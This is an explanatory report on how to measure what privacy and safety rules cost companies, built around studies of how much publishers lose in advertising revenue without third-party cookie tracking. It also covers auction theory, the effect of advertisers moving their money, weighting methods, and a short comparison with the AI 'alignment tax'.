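# Measuring what safety and privacy rules cost companies: evidence from targeted advertising and its use for AI

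## What it means to measure the cost of a safety rule

A safety constraint is a rule, or a company's own decision, that limits a product to protect its users or other people. The term includes privacy limits here. Companies facing such a constraint often say it will cost them a large share of their revenue. Regulators can rarely check this claim, because the cost is the difference between what a company earns under the constraint and what it would have earned without it, and the second amount is not recorded anywhere.

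The best-studied case is online advertising that uses records of people's browsing, where estimates of the cost vary widely. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found that websites earn only about 4% more from an advertisement when advertisers can track the visitor. A year later, in *Appendix F* of its study of online platforms, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, put websites' loss from switching off tracking at about 70%. Some of the gap may be error, but some comes from differences in what the analysts meant by cost, which need to be sorted out before the percentages are compared.

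### How a website sells an advertisement

In online advertising, a publisher is any website or app that sells advertising space. It can sell space directly to an advertiser at an agreed price, but it sells much of it through automated auctions that run each time someone opens a page. Open auctions, in which any advertiser on the network can bid, made up more than 90% of the transactions that Marotta and colleagues studied.

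In outline, an auction starts when the publisher's software, called a supply-side platform, announces that a space is free and sends data about the page, the device and the visitor's location. Advertisers' software, called a demand-side platform, replies with bids. An exchange picks the winner and the advertisement loads, all within a fraction of a second. In the auctions behind the 4% figure, the winner paid the second-highest bid or the publisher's minimum price, whichever was greater, and the publisher received that sum minus the exchange's share. The industry quotes prices per thousand views, and the average in that data was a little over a dollar, or about a tenth of a cent per view.

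The companies between advertiser and publisher keep at least 35% of the value of the advertising that UK newspapers and other content providers sell, according to the CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020). Google is the largest of these companies and works on both sides of the auction. It will continue to do so for now, because a US federal judge ruled in September 2026 that Google must change its practices but need not spin off the business that sells advertisements on other publishers' sites (Axios, *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business*, 2026).

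A third-party cookie is a small file that lets an outside company recognise the same browser on many websites. An advertising exchange can use it to tell bidders that the person now reading a recipe spends most evenings on sites about cars, and a car maker can bid accordingly. Choosing advertisements based on records of a person's past activity is called behavioural targeting. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) describes contextual targeting as matching the advertisement to the search query or the page instead. Without the cookie, the auction still takes place, and bidders can still use the page's topic, the device and the location.

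Advertisers also use cookies to find out whether a person who saw an advertisement later bought something, and bidders may treat a missing cookie as a sign that the visitor is a bot. A measured "value of targeting" can therefore include some value from measurement and fraud detection, although neither the CMA nor Google expected fraud to affect the 70% estimate much. Google planned for several years to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser but dropped the plan in April 2025, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*.

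### The revenue nobody observes

The cost of a constraint is the company's revenue without the constraint minus its revenue with it, over the same period and all else equal. In the advertising case, the constraint is a limit on tracking, so revenue without the constraint means revenue with tracking.

For any single page view only one of these two amounts ever comes into existence. The visitor arrived with a readable cookie, or she did not. The CMA's analysts wrote the effect of blocking the cookie on page view *i* as

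τᵢ = Yᵢ(blocked) − Yᵢ(allowed),

where Y is what the publisher receives. Statisticians call the two Y's potential outcomes. The one that did not happen is the counterfactual, and for a whole company the counterfactual revenue is what it would have earned had the constraint been different and all else the same.

Nobody can observe what a company would have earned without a rule, so every method of estimating the rule's cost uses a stand-in for that figure, such as revenue from other page views, other users, another country, or the same company a year earlier. Some stand-ins are poor, and the previous year's revenue can be one of them. If a publisher's revenue falls by 10% in the year after a privacy rule, a recession may have caused the whole drop. It is also possible that the rule reduced revenue by 20% and that extra advertising in an election year made up half of the loss.

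### One gap, two percentages

Analysts report the gap on two different bases, and readers mix them up easily. The revenue premium is the gap as a share of revenue without tracking. The revenue loss is the same gap as a share of revenue with tracking. If a publisher earns N without tracking and W with it, then

premium = (W − N) / N and loss = (W − N) / W.

Since W equals N × (1 + premium), it follows that

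loss = premium / (1 + premium), and premium = loss / (1 − loss).

| Figure as reported | Earned with tracking for each $1.00 earned without | Premium | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% premium | $1.04 | 4% | 3.8% |
| 52% loss | $2.08 | 108% | 52% |
| 70% loss | $3.33 | 233% | 70% |
| 98% loss | $50.00 | 4,900% | 98% |

The last row comes from a 2019 article in *The American Prospect*, quoted by Marotta and colleagues, which said that an advertisement without a third-party cookie sells for 2% of the price of the same advertisement with one. If revenue cannot fall below zero, a loss cannot exceed 100%, but a premium has no upper limit, so people who want an alarming figure will prefer the premium when the gap is large. At 4% the two measures barely differ. The two headline estimates remain far apart on either measure, at 3.8% and 70% as losses and 4% and 233% as premiums.

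The 70% is a share only of revenue from advertising sold through Google's systems to people whose browsers carried cookies. A newspaper that also sells subscriptions, or sells some ad space directly to advertisers, would lose a smaller share of its total income.

### Different questions about cost

Suppose advertisers spend $100 a day on 100 visitors, $1 on each. If they can't track one of those visitors, they may bid only 30 cents for her and move the other 70 cents to people they can still track. The measured loss is 70%. If they can't track any of the 100, they have no tracked visitors to move the money to. They might still spend the full $100, in which case publishers lose nothing, or they might move most of it to television. The 70% loss measured for one visitor is compatible with either outcome.

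Spending that moves from the restricted part of a market to the unrestricted part is called displacement, and it can badly distort a comparison between the two. Suppose 100 visitors bring in $1 each, and tracking then stops for half of them. Revenue from that half falls to 30 cents each, and the lost money all goes to the other half, who now bring in $1.70 each. Comparing the halves gives a loss of 82%, although total revenue is still $100. A legislator usually needs to know the market-wide effect, meaning the change in revenue when the constraint applies to everyone and buyers and sellers have adapted. The CMA's analysts said explicitly that they had not measured this. They wrote that advertisers in 2019 had no reason to bid for people they could not identify when billions of identifiable ones were on offer, and they expected a general ban to cost publishers significantly less than their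 own figure. That expectation is reasonable, but the experiment could not test it.

Early estimates of the loss from restricting tracking can also be too high or too low. They can be too high because, after losing tracking, publishers can improve contextual targeting or rely more on data from their own readers, and some companies will turn to covert substitutes such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its particular mix of settings. They can be too low because some losses take time to appear. News UK, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, told the CMA that the damage from Apple's removal of third-party cookies from its Safari browser in 2017 had built up over a long period.

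When only one publisher gives up tracking, it is under a unilateral constraint, because its competitors can still offer advertisers what it no longer can. A law that binds the publisher and all its competitors is a common constraint. Who counts as a competitor is not always obvious. In Google's experiment, blocking third-party cookies had almost no effect on revenue from YouTube, which relies on Google's own cookies. A ban on third-party cookies would be a common constraint for all newspapers but would leave them at a disadvantage against the largest platforms, which would keep their own data.

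Most published estimates are of revenue, but owners care about profit. Tracking has costs, including compliance with data protection law, so a publisher that gains 4% in revenue from tracking could keep only part of that gain, or none of it. But a small fall in revenue can also cause a large fall in profit. A publisher with revenue of $100 and fixed costs of $90 loses half its profit when revenue falls by 5%.

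Finally, Marotta and colleagues warn that their 4% figure, which covers only publishers, does not capture the value of behavioural advertising to everyone involved. If advertisers pay much more for tracked visitors and publishers receive only a little more, the companies in between may be keeping the difference, and a ban would fall mainly on them. The revenue figures also leave out effects on consumers, so a loss to sellers of advertising is not necessarily a loss to society. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues showed 487 people products from advertisements targeted at them alongside competing products found through ordinary search. The targeted products tended to come from lower-quality vendors, and identical products tended to cost more in the targeted advertisements than in the search results.

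### Telling cause from coincidence

The main danger in any comparison that isn't a designed experiment is confounding, which occurs when the two groups differ in some other way that also affects the outcome. In the data behind the 4% estimate, a thousand views sold for $1.18 with a cookie and $0.74 without, a raw premium of 59%. But 12% of advertisements on phones lacked a cookie, against 4% on desktop computers, and space on phones was cheaper on average ($1.08 against $1.26). Part of the raw gap therefore reflects the difference between phones and desktops. After Marotta and colleagues adjusted for device, browser, location, website and many other factors, a premium of about 4% remained. Such adjustment works only for recorded differences, and the researchers had no direct record of visitors' incomes, for example.

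A randomised experiment deals with confounding by assigning people to groups at random. In the trial that the CMA analysed, Google assigned each sampled user with equal probability either to business as usual or to a group whose cookies its systems could not read. With enough users, random assignment makes the groups nearly alike in phones, incomes and every other trait, measured or not, so the only systematic cause of a later difference in revenue is whether Google could read the cookies. This holds for the people in the trial under its conditions, but randomisation does not remove displacement.

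A confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because the analysts saw only a sample. Over many repeated samples, 95% intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time. The CMA's estimate of 70% has a standard error of half a percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 71%. The sampling error is small, but estimates from the same data ranged from 36% to 72%, depending on which users and publishers the analysts included and how they allowed for advertisements that had dropped out of the records. The interval doesn't reflect the effect of these choices, so a narrow interval is weak evidence that an estimate measures the right thing.

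### Why regulators want the number and companies hold it

A regulator can use a cost estimate in at least three ways. It must judge whether a rule is proportionate, meaning that the protection is worth the burden, and a rule that takes 4% of publishers' advertising revenue needs less justification than one that takes 70%. It must decide on timing, because a longer transition period would avoid much of the loss if most of it comes from the first months of adjustment. It may also have to consider compensation or other help for those who lose most. The CMA also wanted to know whether large platforms' stores of data protect them from competition, and whether to require that people get a choice about personalised advertising.

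The company is in a far better position to answer. Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the Black Box*, an account of this work by CMA staff, point out that outsiders typically cannot trace a sale in the open market from advertiser to publisher, and cannot tell from auction results how a platform adjusted prices for the quality of an advertisement. A large platform routinely sees much of this. It can also run an experiment whenever it likes, choose the users and the duration, and decide whether to publish. A company that opposes a rule has an interest in a high cost estimate. Even Google, however, records only the sales in which its own systems take part, and neither it nor the CMA has ever observed a market without third-party cookies.

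AI developers face the same problem in measuring the alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making an AI system safe and well-behaved, relative to a system without that work. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the AI researcher Jan Leike divides it into lost performance, development expense and delay. Measuring the tax again requires a counterfactual, the revenue the company would have earned from a less restricted product. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and spread less widely. But he notes that the products differed in several other respects, so the effect of the safeguards is confounded. He thinks that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market if the constraint is unilateral, meaning that competitors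 do not face it. The tax can also be negative, because customers often prefer the better-behaved model. The constraint also needs a precise description, since "alignment" has several meanings. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and work against it in another.

### When an estimate counts as verified

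A verified estimate is one that someone independent of the company can check from raw data or repeat. Thornton and colleagues describe what this took in practice. The CMA had legal power to demand information, and it asked for records of individual transactions rather than totals calculated by the companies, so its analysts could change the method when they found a problem. They could also share their code with the companies, which lowers the risk of mistakes.

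By this standard the 70% estimate does fairly well. The CMA reran Google's analysis on the UK data and then corrected it. But Google had designed the experiment, had deleted some of the data before the CMA asked for it, and had left out many users who were signed in to Google accounts. The 4% estimate comes from academics who used a media company's proprietary records of individual sales, so another team would need the company's consent to repeat the work. A check is also limited to what the data cover. The CMA could recompute the effect of removing cookies for a small random share of users, but Google's data did not include the effect of removing them for everyone.

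## What auction theory predicts about targeting and revenue

In economists' models of second-price auctions, the kind behind the 4% estimate, the revenue premium that publishers get from targeting can be large, small or negative. Advertisers will usually pay more for a visitor they know to be interested in their product, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid, and the information from tracking can raise the highest bid while lowering the second.

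### The thin-market argument

Suppose half of a website's visitors are car fans and half are gardeners, and the only bidders are one car maker and one seed company. Each bidder gains $2 from showing its advertisement to a matching visitor and nothing from a mismatch. In a second-price auction, an advertiser does best to bid exactly what the view is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

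Without tracking, a view is worth $1 on average to each company, so both bid $1 and the publisher earns $1. With tracking, the car maker bids $2 for a car fan and the seed company bids nothing, so the publisher earns $0. Targeting doubles the value of the advertising, from an average of $1 a view to $2, but the advertisers keep all of it.

With a second car maker and a second seed company, all four companies bid $1 without tracking, and the publisher still earns $1. With tracking, both car makers bid $2 for every car fan and both seed companies bid $2 for every gardener, so the publisher earns $2. The premium rises from minus 100% to plus 100%. With two car makers and only one seed company, ads shown to car fans sell for $2 and ads shown to gardeners sell for nothing. The average is $1, the same as without tracking, so the premium is zero. A match is worth $2 to the advertiser in all three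 cases, so evidence that targeting works well for advertisers is not enough to show that publishers gain from it.

Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Online Advertising*, described a possible case of narrow targeting lowering prices. Facebook's suggested price for reaching Harvard economics majors was between 3 and 13 cents a click, while advertisements aimed at all Harvard graduates were running at 54 to 71 cents. They think it more likely that few advertisers wanted so narrow a group than that economics majors are worse customers, though they concede that the second may be true. Part of their explanation is that someone has to work out each bid and monitor the results, so an advertiser that expects to lose will not bother bidding. If only one advertiser bids, the view sells at the minimum price. A publisher that sells N similar views as a single product needs only N + 1 serious bids to get a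 nearly competitive price. Selling each view separately takes 2N bids, and the bidders have to happen to spread themselves out so that there are two for each view.

### How many bidders are enough

Hummel and McAfee (2016), in *When Does Improved Targeting Increase Revenue?*, worked out how much competition a publisher needs. The authors, economists at Google and Microsoft, assumed that each advertiser's value for a view is an independent draw from a probability distribution. Without targeting, advertisers know only the average of their distribution and bid that. With targeting, each learns its exact value first. If *n* advertisers share the same distribution, the publisher earns the average value without targeting and the second-highest value with it. The expected difference is

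Δₙ = ∫ [F(v) − nF(v)ⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)F(v)ⁿ] dv,

where F(v) is the probability that an advertiser's value is at most v. Targeting raises revenue when Δₙ is positive.

With two bidders, targeting always lowers revenue, because the second-highest value is the lower of the two, which on average falls below the mean. Board (2009) has a similar result. With three bidders, the second-highest value is the median, so the effect depends on whether the shape of the distribution tends to put the median above or below the mean. With four or more, targeting raises revenue if very high values are not too common. These results for similar bidders also hold in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid.

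The premium varies in size as well as sign. The table gives the formula's results for two textbook distributions, a uniform one, in which values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and an exponential one, in which most values are low and a few are high.

| Number of bidders | Premium, even spread | Premium, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −33% | −50% |
| 3 | 0% | −17% |
| 4 | +20% | +8% |
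| 10 | +64% | +93% |
| 20 | +81% | +160% |

In the exponential case, four bidders give a premium not far from the 4% that Marotta and colleagues found, and about 42 bidders give the 233% that corresponds to the CMA's estimate. Real auctions are more complicated, so the calculation does not support either figure, but it does mean that nobody can dismiss either on theoretical grounds alone. In Chen and Stallaert's (2014) model of behavioural advertising, which Marotta and colleagues summarise, a publisher's revenue could also nearly double in some circumstances and fall in others.

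Targeting can reduce revenue even with more than four bidders. Suppose ten advertisers bid, and each has a 1% chance of finding that a visitor is worth $1 to it and a 99% chance of finding that she is worth nothing. Without tracking, they all bid one cent. With tracking, the publisher earns $1 only if at least two advertisers value the visitor at $1. This happens about 0.43% of the time, so average revenue falls by 57%. In this example, targeting raises revenue only if each advertiser's chance of valuing a visitor at $1 exceeds roughly 2.5%. Some behavioural targeting may resemble this case, such as when a shop wants to reach only people who have already looked at its products.

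Advertisers also differ in size. Hummel and McAfee modelled firms that each have many products and advertise whichever suits the visitor best. In this model, targeting raises revenue if the strongest firm wins less than 30.4% of the auctions. Above that share, targeting raises revenue only if the second-strongest firm is small enough and the remaining firms provide enough competition.

The publisher's revenue also depends on how many advertisers can use the data. In one of their examples with otherwise similar bidders, the publisher is indifferent when one advertiser can target, gains when two can, and loses when three can. A rule that takes data away from some advertisers but not others could therefore raise or lower revenue.

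### Minimum prices and partial information

Publishers can limit their losses in thin markets by setting a minimum price, which economists call a reserve price. In the example with one car maker and one seed company, a minimum of $1.90 would raise revenue with tracking from $0 to $1.90, and the premium from minus 100% to plus 90%. The minimum works this well only because the publisher knows exactly what a match is worth. When values vary, the publisher leaves some views unsold if the minimum is too high and earns less than it could if the minimum is too low. Hummel and McAfee found that with two similar bidders, targeting still typically lowers revenue even if the publisher chooses the best possible minimum. *Buy-it-now or Take-a-chance*, a paper on auction design, similarly argues that when matches are rare, a second-price auction earns little because two advertisers seldom match the same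 view, and a high fixed price fails because often no advertiser matches.

So far this section has compared full information with none, but a ban on third-party cookies would still leave advertisers with some. Bergemann and Bonatti (2011), in *Targeting in Advertising Markets*, found that the price of advertising first rises and then falls as targeting improves. In a market past that peak, a rule that made targeting slightly less precise could raise prices, while one that removed nearly all targeting might lower them. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, showed that a seller in a second-price auction earns the most by letting bidders learn their exact values when these are low and hiding the differences among high values, where competition is weak. Any estimate of what cookies add to revenue therefore depends on what information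 advertisers would still have without them.

### When advertisers move their money

In the models above, each advertiser bids what a view is worth to it, regardless of what it spends on other views. If advertisers behaved this way, removing the cookie from one view would lower its price by exactly as much as removing cookies from every view, and a small experiment would correctly measure the effect on a whole market. But when budgets are limited, money spent on one view is unavailable for others, so the two price drops can differ.

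Suppose again that advertisers have a fixed $100 to spend on 100 views, and that they pay twice as much for a view with a cookie as for one without. If one view loses its cookie, it sells for about $0.50, and the other 99 rise from $1 to about $1.005 each. If every view loses its cookie, each sells for $1 again. An experiment that removes one cookie therefore measures a 50% loss, even though removing them all would leave total revenue unchanged, because it captures the relative price of the two kinds of view but not advertisers' total spending.

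Displacement is also hard to detect in a small test, because the price of the remaining tracked views rises by only half a percent. If half the views lost their cookies, those views would sell for $0.67 and the tracked views for $1.33. The measured loss would again be 50%, but an analyst who knew the earlier price of $1 would notice that the price of tracked views had risen by a third.

Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) raise this objection in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*. They argue that existing research on publishers cannot show what the market would look like without targeting. The objection applies to the 4% estimate, which Acquisti helped produce, as well as to the high ones.

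The true loss can also be larger than the measured one, because advertisers can move their spending to search engines or social media, where the platform has its own data about users. Suppose that after all 100 views lose their cookies, advertisers move $30 of the $100 to those platforms. Publishers then earn 70 cents a view and lose 30%, less than the 50% in the experiment. If advertisers move $60, publishers earn 40 cents a view and lose 60%, more than in the experiment.

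A small test can miss this because it gives advertisers little reason to leave. An advertiser that can track 99 out of 100 visitors still learns which of its ads lead to sales, so it keeps its campaign running and buys the occasional untracked view. If it can't track anyone, it may end the campaign. That would leave fewer bidders in each auction, which can lower the price the remaining advertisers pay.

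Some evidence suggests that advertisers' budgets are not fixed. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* used Meta's records of individual advertisers to study Apple's App Tracking Transparency, a 2021 policy that requires iPhone apps to ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Greater exposure to the policy led advertisers to spend less. If the spending data cover only Meta, though, some of that money may have gone to its rivals. A fall in advertisers' spending is also not the same as a loss to websites.

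Some publishers might even gain if no company could track readers. Moradi and colleagues give the example of a company that sells golf equipment. It once had to advertise in golf magazines to reach golfers, but tracking lets it find the same readers on TikTok or the website of *The New York Times*. Companies such as Google, rather than the magazine, now match advertisers with these readers. Without tracking, some of that business might return to the magazine. An experiment that blocked cookies for only a few of the magazine's readers would not measure this gain, because advertisers could still find most golfers elsewhere.

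### How advertising networks adapt

Over a longer period, the companies that run the auctions can change their technology. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*, by Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, summarises a model of this by Ding and colleagues (2025). In the model, if a privacy rule is strict and a substitute for the lost tracking is cheap to develop, advertising networks invest in the substitute, and publishers' revenue per view can be higher than before the rule. Advertisers also move money from automated auctions to direct contracts with publishers. An estimate of publishers' losses based only on auction records would then be too high, because it would leave out the extra income from direct sales.

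Kircher and colleagues found that ad prices recovered after Apple blocked third-party cookies on iPhones, but they doubt that the outcome would be the same under every kind of rule. A worldwide ban on these cookies would leave no ad views with cookies for advertisers to bid up, though the industry could still use substitutes. A ban on all the main targeting techniques would rule out the substitutes too, and they expect it to cost publishers more. If revenue recovers because companies have found another way to track people, the rule is cheap partly because it protects fewer people than regulators intended.

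### What an investigator should record

To explain a measured premium, an investigator needs the number of bidders and the two highest bids for each view, with and without a cookie. Prices alone don't show whether untracked views sell for less because every advertiser values them less or because several advertisers have stopped bidding. In the second case, the loss could shrink if bidders return or grow if more leave.

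The investigator also needs each publisher's minimum price and a record of how often that minimum determined what the winner paid. When only one advertiser bids, the winner pays the minimum, so a publisher that sets a lower minimum for untracked visitors will create a premium for tracked ones through its own pricing.

Campaign records can show whether budgets are fixed. If advertisers regularly spend their whole budget, and the price of tracked views rises when other views lose their cookies, displacement is probably large. Varying the share of affected views across otherwise similar markets would be a better test than a single small experiment, because larger shares make the price rise easier to detect.

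Finding out where displaced money goes is harder, because the investigator would have to follow the same advertisers across open auctions, direct contracts, search, social media and television, before and after the change. No exchange has all of these records, so a regulator would need to collect many of them from advertisers or other platforms.

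## Studies of advertising sales records

Ad exchanges and publishers keep records of the ad views they sell, including the price and whether the visitor's browser carried a cookie. Several research teams have used these records to compare sales with and without tracking, and their estimates of the loss without tracking range from about 4% to more than 60%. The estimates vary partly because publishers differ in how much they depend on tracking, but they also depend heavily on what the researchers adjusted for. In one study, a single adjustment cut the estimated loss from 42% to 18%.

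### The main studies

In 2014, the economists Howard Beales and Jeffrey Eisenach published one of the earlier studies, which the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade group, had commissioned. According to MediaPost's *Tracking Data Boosts CPMs On Ad Exchanges*, they examined 3 million sales from one August week on two exchanges. The alliance announced that a cookie raised the average price by 60% to 200%, which means a loss of 37.5% to 67% when the cookie is missing. Google gives almost the same range, and links the low end to new cookies and the high end to older ones. Beales (2019), in *Public Goods, Private Information*, reports larger gaps. He puts the price with a cookie at about three times the price without one. For a 90-day-old cookie, he puts it at 3.7 times on one exchange and 7.1 times on the other, and the latter means a loss of 86% without the cookie.

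Advertising Age's *Behavioral Advertising Might Not Be As Crucial As You Think* objected that in one of the study's tests the gain was only about 30 cents per thousand views. But a thousand views sold for an average of 47 cents in that test, so the gain was large relative to the price.

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) studied people who had opted out of behavioural targeting through AdChoices, the American ad industry's opt-out programme. Their ad views brought in 52% less on the exchange than comparable views by other people. The comparison held constant the ad's placement, the day and hour, the visitor's browser and region, and the kinds of site the visitor had looked at before, according to Johnson's lecture slides, *Economics of Digital Ad Identity*. People who had opted out accounted for only 0.23% of American ad views, so displacement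 could explain much of the 52% difference.

Marotta and colleagues used about 2 million sales from 60 websites of one US media company during a week in May 2016. The paper presents its headline 4% and a difference of about $0.00008 per advertisement as one finding, but the two figures come from different calculations and do not match. After adjustment, a thousand views earned the publisher about $1.02 with a cookie and $0.93 without. That difference of about $0.00008 per advertisement is a 9% premium over views without a cookie, or an 8% loss if the cookie is removed. The 4% comes from a calculation that used the logarithm of revenue, which measures a typical percentage change, so a 10% rise on a cheap view counts as much as a 10% rise on an expensive one. Because a publisher's income depends on dollars, and expensive views bring in more of them, the 8% is a better guide to what this publisher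 would lose.

*The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2024) uses two data sets. The first covers 42 million views on the sites of 111 publishers, sold through a European exchange in April 2016. A thousand views sold for $0.69 with tracking and $0.27 without, a raw loss of 60%. After adjustment, the paper's preferred estimate of the loss is 18%. The second data set covers 218 million views in 10,526 phone apps in the autumn of 2023. The adjusted loss in the apps was 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States.

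| Study | Records | Loss without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Beales and Eisenach | Two exchanges, one week of 2013 | 37.5% to 67% |
| Johnson and colleagues | One exchange, people who opted out | 52% |
| Marotta and colleagues | One US media company, one week of 2016 | 4% (logarithms) or 8% (dollars) |
| Laub and colleagues, websites | 111 publishers, two weeks of 2016 | 18% or 42%, depending on the controls |
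| Laub and colleagues, apps | 10,526 apps, six weeks of 2023 | 23% (EU), 47% (US) |

Laub and colleagues also tried to separate the value of recognising a visitor from the value of knowing her browsing history. In the website data, an identifier alone added 20 cents per thousand views, and a record of the topics she had read about added only 0.2 cents more. They conclude that a rule could restrict browsing histories at little cost to publishers if it left identifiers in place. That may be too hopeful, because their history variable counts visits to 13 types of website and so would not include a shop's own record that a visitor had left shoes in her basket. The shop needs only the identifier to find her again, and the 20 cents probably includes what shops pay to reach such visitors.

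### How the weighting method works

To deal with confounding, Marotta and colleagues used augmented inverse probability weighting, and Laub and colleagues used it to check their main result. The method has three steps.

1. For each view *i*, estimate the probability πᵢ that it carries a cookie, given recorded details Xᵢ such as the browser, device, location and website.
2. Predict two prices for the view: m₁(Xᵢ), based on sales with a cookie, and m₀(Xᵢ), based on sales without one.
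3. Correct the predictions with the actual prices, giving extra weight to views that the first step made unlikely.

The estimated average effect of a cookie is then

(1/n) Σ [ m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ(Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ))/πᵢ − (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ))/(1 − πᵢ) ],

where n is the number of views, Yᵢ is the actual price, and Tᵢ is 1 if the view had a cookie and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a website sells 100 desktop views and 100 phone views. Of the desktop views, 90 have a cookie and sell for $2.20 per thousand, and the other 10 sell for $2.00. Of the phone views, 50 have a cookie and sell for $1.10, and the other 50 sell for $1.00. A cookie adds 10% on both devices. But the raw averages are $1.81 with a cookie and $1.17 without, a premium of 55%, because most of the views with a cookie are on desktops, where views sell for more with or without one.

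Weighting removes this distortion. A desktop view had a 10% chance of lacking a cookie, so each of the 10 desktop views without one counts ten times, and together they represent all 100. Each desktop view with a cookie counts 1/0.9 times, and each phone view counts twice. The weighted averages are $1.65 with a cookie and $1.50 without, which gives the correct premium of 10%.

Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it can correct for mistakes in either the predicted prices or the weights, as long as the other is right. Suppose the weights are right, but an analyst wrongly predicts $1.50 for a desktop view without a cookie. The 10 actual sales each exceed the prediction by 50 cents, and each counts ten times, so the formula adds back 50 cents for all 100 desktop views. If the predictions are right but the probabilities are wrong, actual prices match the predictions on average,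 so the formula adds zero on average even with the wrong weights.

Miller (2025), in *Who Benefits from the Data Economy?*, warns that this protection disappears when both models are wrong. A trait missing from the records can make both wrong. Suppose views by wealthy visitors sell for $2 and views by others for $1, whether or not the visitor has a cookie. Of 100 wealthy visitors, 80 delete their cookies, and of 100 others, only 20 do. An analyst with no information on wealth will give every view a 50% chance of having a cookie, so the weights change nothing. The average price is $1.20 with a cookie and $1.80 without, and the method gives a cookie premium of minus 33% when the true premium is zero. If poorer visitors deleted their cookies more often, cookies would seem to raise prices.

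Wealth may be a particular concern, because Johnson and colleagues found higher opt-out rates in wealthier American cities. In Marotta and colleagues' data, US views without a cookie came from areas with a slightly higher median income ($64,325 against $61,612). Adjusting for local income left their result about the same, although incomes vary a lot within an area.

Marotta and colleagues and Laub and colleagues both answer that advertisers cannot pay for a trait they cannot see, and that the records contain what the advertisers saw. This argument is good for views without a cookie, since two untracked visitors with the same phone, in the same city, on the same page should attract the same bids whatever their incomes. It is weaker for views with a cookie, because the cookie gives advertisers a browsing history, and people who delete cookies might have more or less valuable histories than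 people who keep them. The records are therefore better for estimating what publishers would lose if they could no longer track the visitors they track now than for estimating what they would gain by tracking everyone. A regulator considering a ban mainly needs to know the loss. The distinction hardly matters in Laub and colleagues' website data, where they estimate 18.1% for currently tracked views and 18.3% for all views.

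### Adjusting for too much

An analyst can also remove part of the cookie's effect by adjusting for something the cookie changes, such as which advertiser buys the view. Suppose a retailer pays $3 per view to reach people who have visited its shop, and a soft-drink brand pays $1 to reach anyone. Of 100 tracked views, each buys 50, so the average price is $2. The retailer cannot recognise its customers in 100 untracked views, so the brand buys them all for $1 each, and the publisher earns 50% less. But if the analyst compares only sales to the same advertiser, the estimated loss is zero, because the brand pays $1 in both cases and the retailer has no untracked purchases to compare.

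Something like this probably happened in the website study by Laub and colleagues. Adjusting for the visitor's device and location, the time, the publisher, and the ad's position and format reduced the estimated loss from a raw 61% to 42%. Also adjusting for the advertiser's identity reduced it to 18%. They suggest that some advertisers bid mainly for people they can track. If so, a publisher that lost tracking would also lose those advertisers' bids, a loss that the 18% figure excludes.

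There is a case for adjusting for the advertiser, because some advertisers pay more for reasons unrelated to cookies, and an analyst who ignores this might credit cookies with the difference. The retailer might also make lower bids for untracked visitors if it had no others to bid on. Still, the 18% is an estimate of how much less the same advertiser pays for an untracked visitor, while the 42% is closer to how much less a publisher earns from one in today's market. Laub and colleagues treat the 23% loss in European apps as support for their 18%, but the app study did not adjust for the advertiser, so it is fairer to compare its 23% with the 42%, which is much further away.

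Marotta and colleagues also adjusted for the winning advertiser and the minimum price. If the publisher or the exchange set lower minimums for visitors without cookies, comparing only views with equal minimums would hide that part of the loss. In their model, each extra dollar in the minimum is associated with about 95 cents more revenue, so even a modest difference in minimums would matter. The draft includes no model estimate without these controls, but the loss before any adjustment was 37%. That is well below the 60% in the European data, so the choice of controls probably does not explain all of the difference between this publisher and others.

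### Following the same cookie over time

Beales and Eisenach found that older cookies fetch higher prices, but they were comparing different people. A cookie reaches 90 days only if its owner doesn't delete it, and people who keep their cookies may have been worth more to advertisers from the start. Miller and Skiera (2023), in *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions*, avoided this problem by following 54,127 cookies on a European exchange for about two and a half years. Only about 13% of them became more valuable per day as they aged. The average cookie lasted 279 days and brought in €2.52 over its life, while the cookies that gained value brought in about four times as much.

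Miller and Skiera used these results to estimate the cost of limiting cookie lifetimes, which Italy caps at 12 months and Spain at 24. When a cookie expires, the browser can accept a new one, so publishers lose only the extra value that comes with age. The estimated cost is about 9% of the value of all cookies, or €904 million a year in Europe, for a one-year limit, and about 5% for a two-year limit. The true cost may be lower because the sample consisted of cookies active on one day in April 2015, and long-lived cookies are more likely than short-lived ones to be active on any given day.

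### The dispute over the 4%

The 4% figure was public before anyone outside the team could check it. TechCrunch reported that one of the researchers had cited the findings at a hearing of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before the full paper came out in May 2019. Google released the results of its own experiment that August, partly in response. It attributed the low figure to the study's use of a single publisher and to the difficulty of drawing conclusions from data without random assignment.

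Marotta and colleagues say their result may not apply to publishers of a different size or type. The media company they studied owned mostly lifestyle, fashion and news sites, and an advertiser can guess a lot about someone reading a fashion magazine. Laub and colleagues found that publishers with a specialised subject lost only about 1% without tracking, compared with 27% for those with broad content. Johnson, whose own estimate is 52%, made a similar point in AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know That Cookies Increase Ad Revenue*. He called the 4% "rather low" but suggested that the publisher might be a premium one with valuable contextual targeting. A small loss at this company is therefore believable, but it is a poor basis for predicting losses at a general news site.

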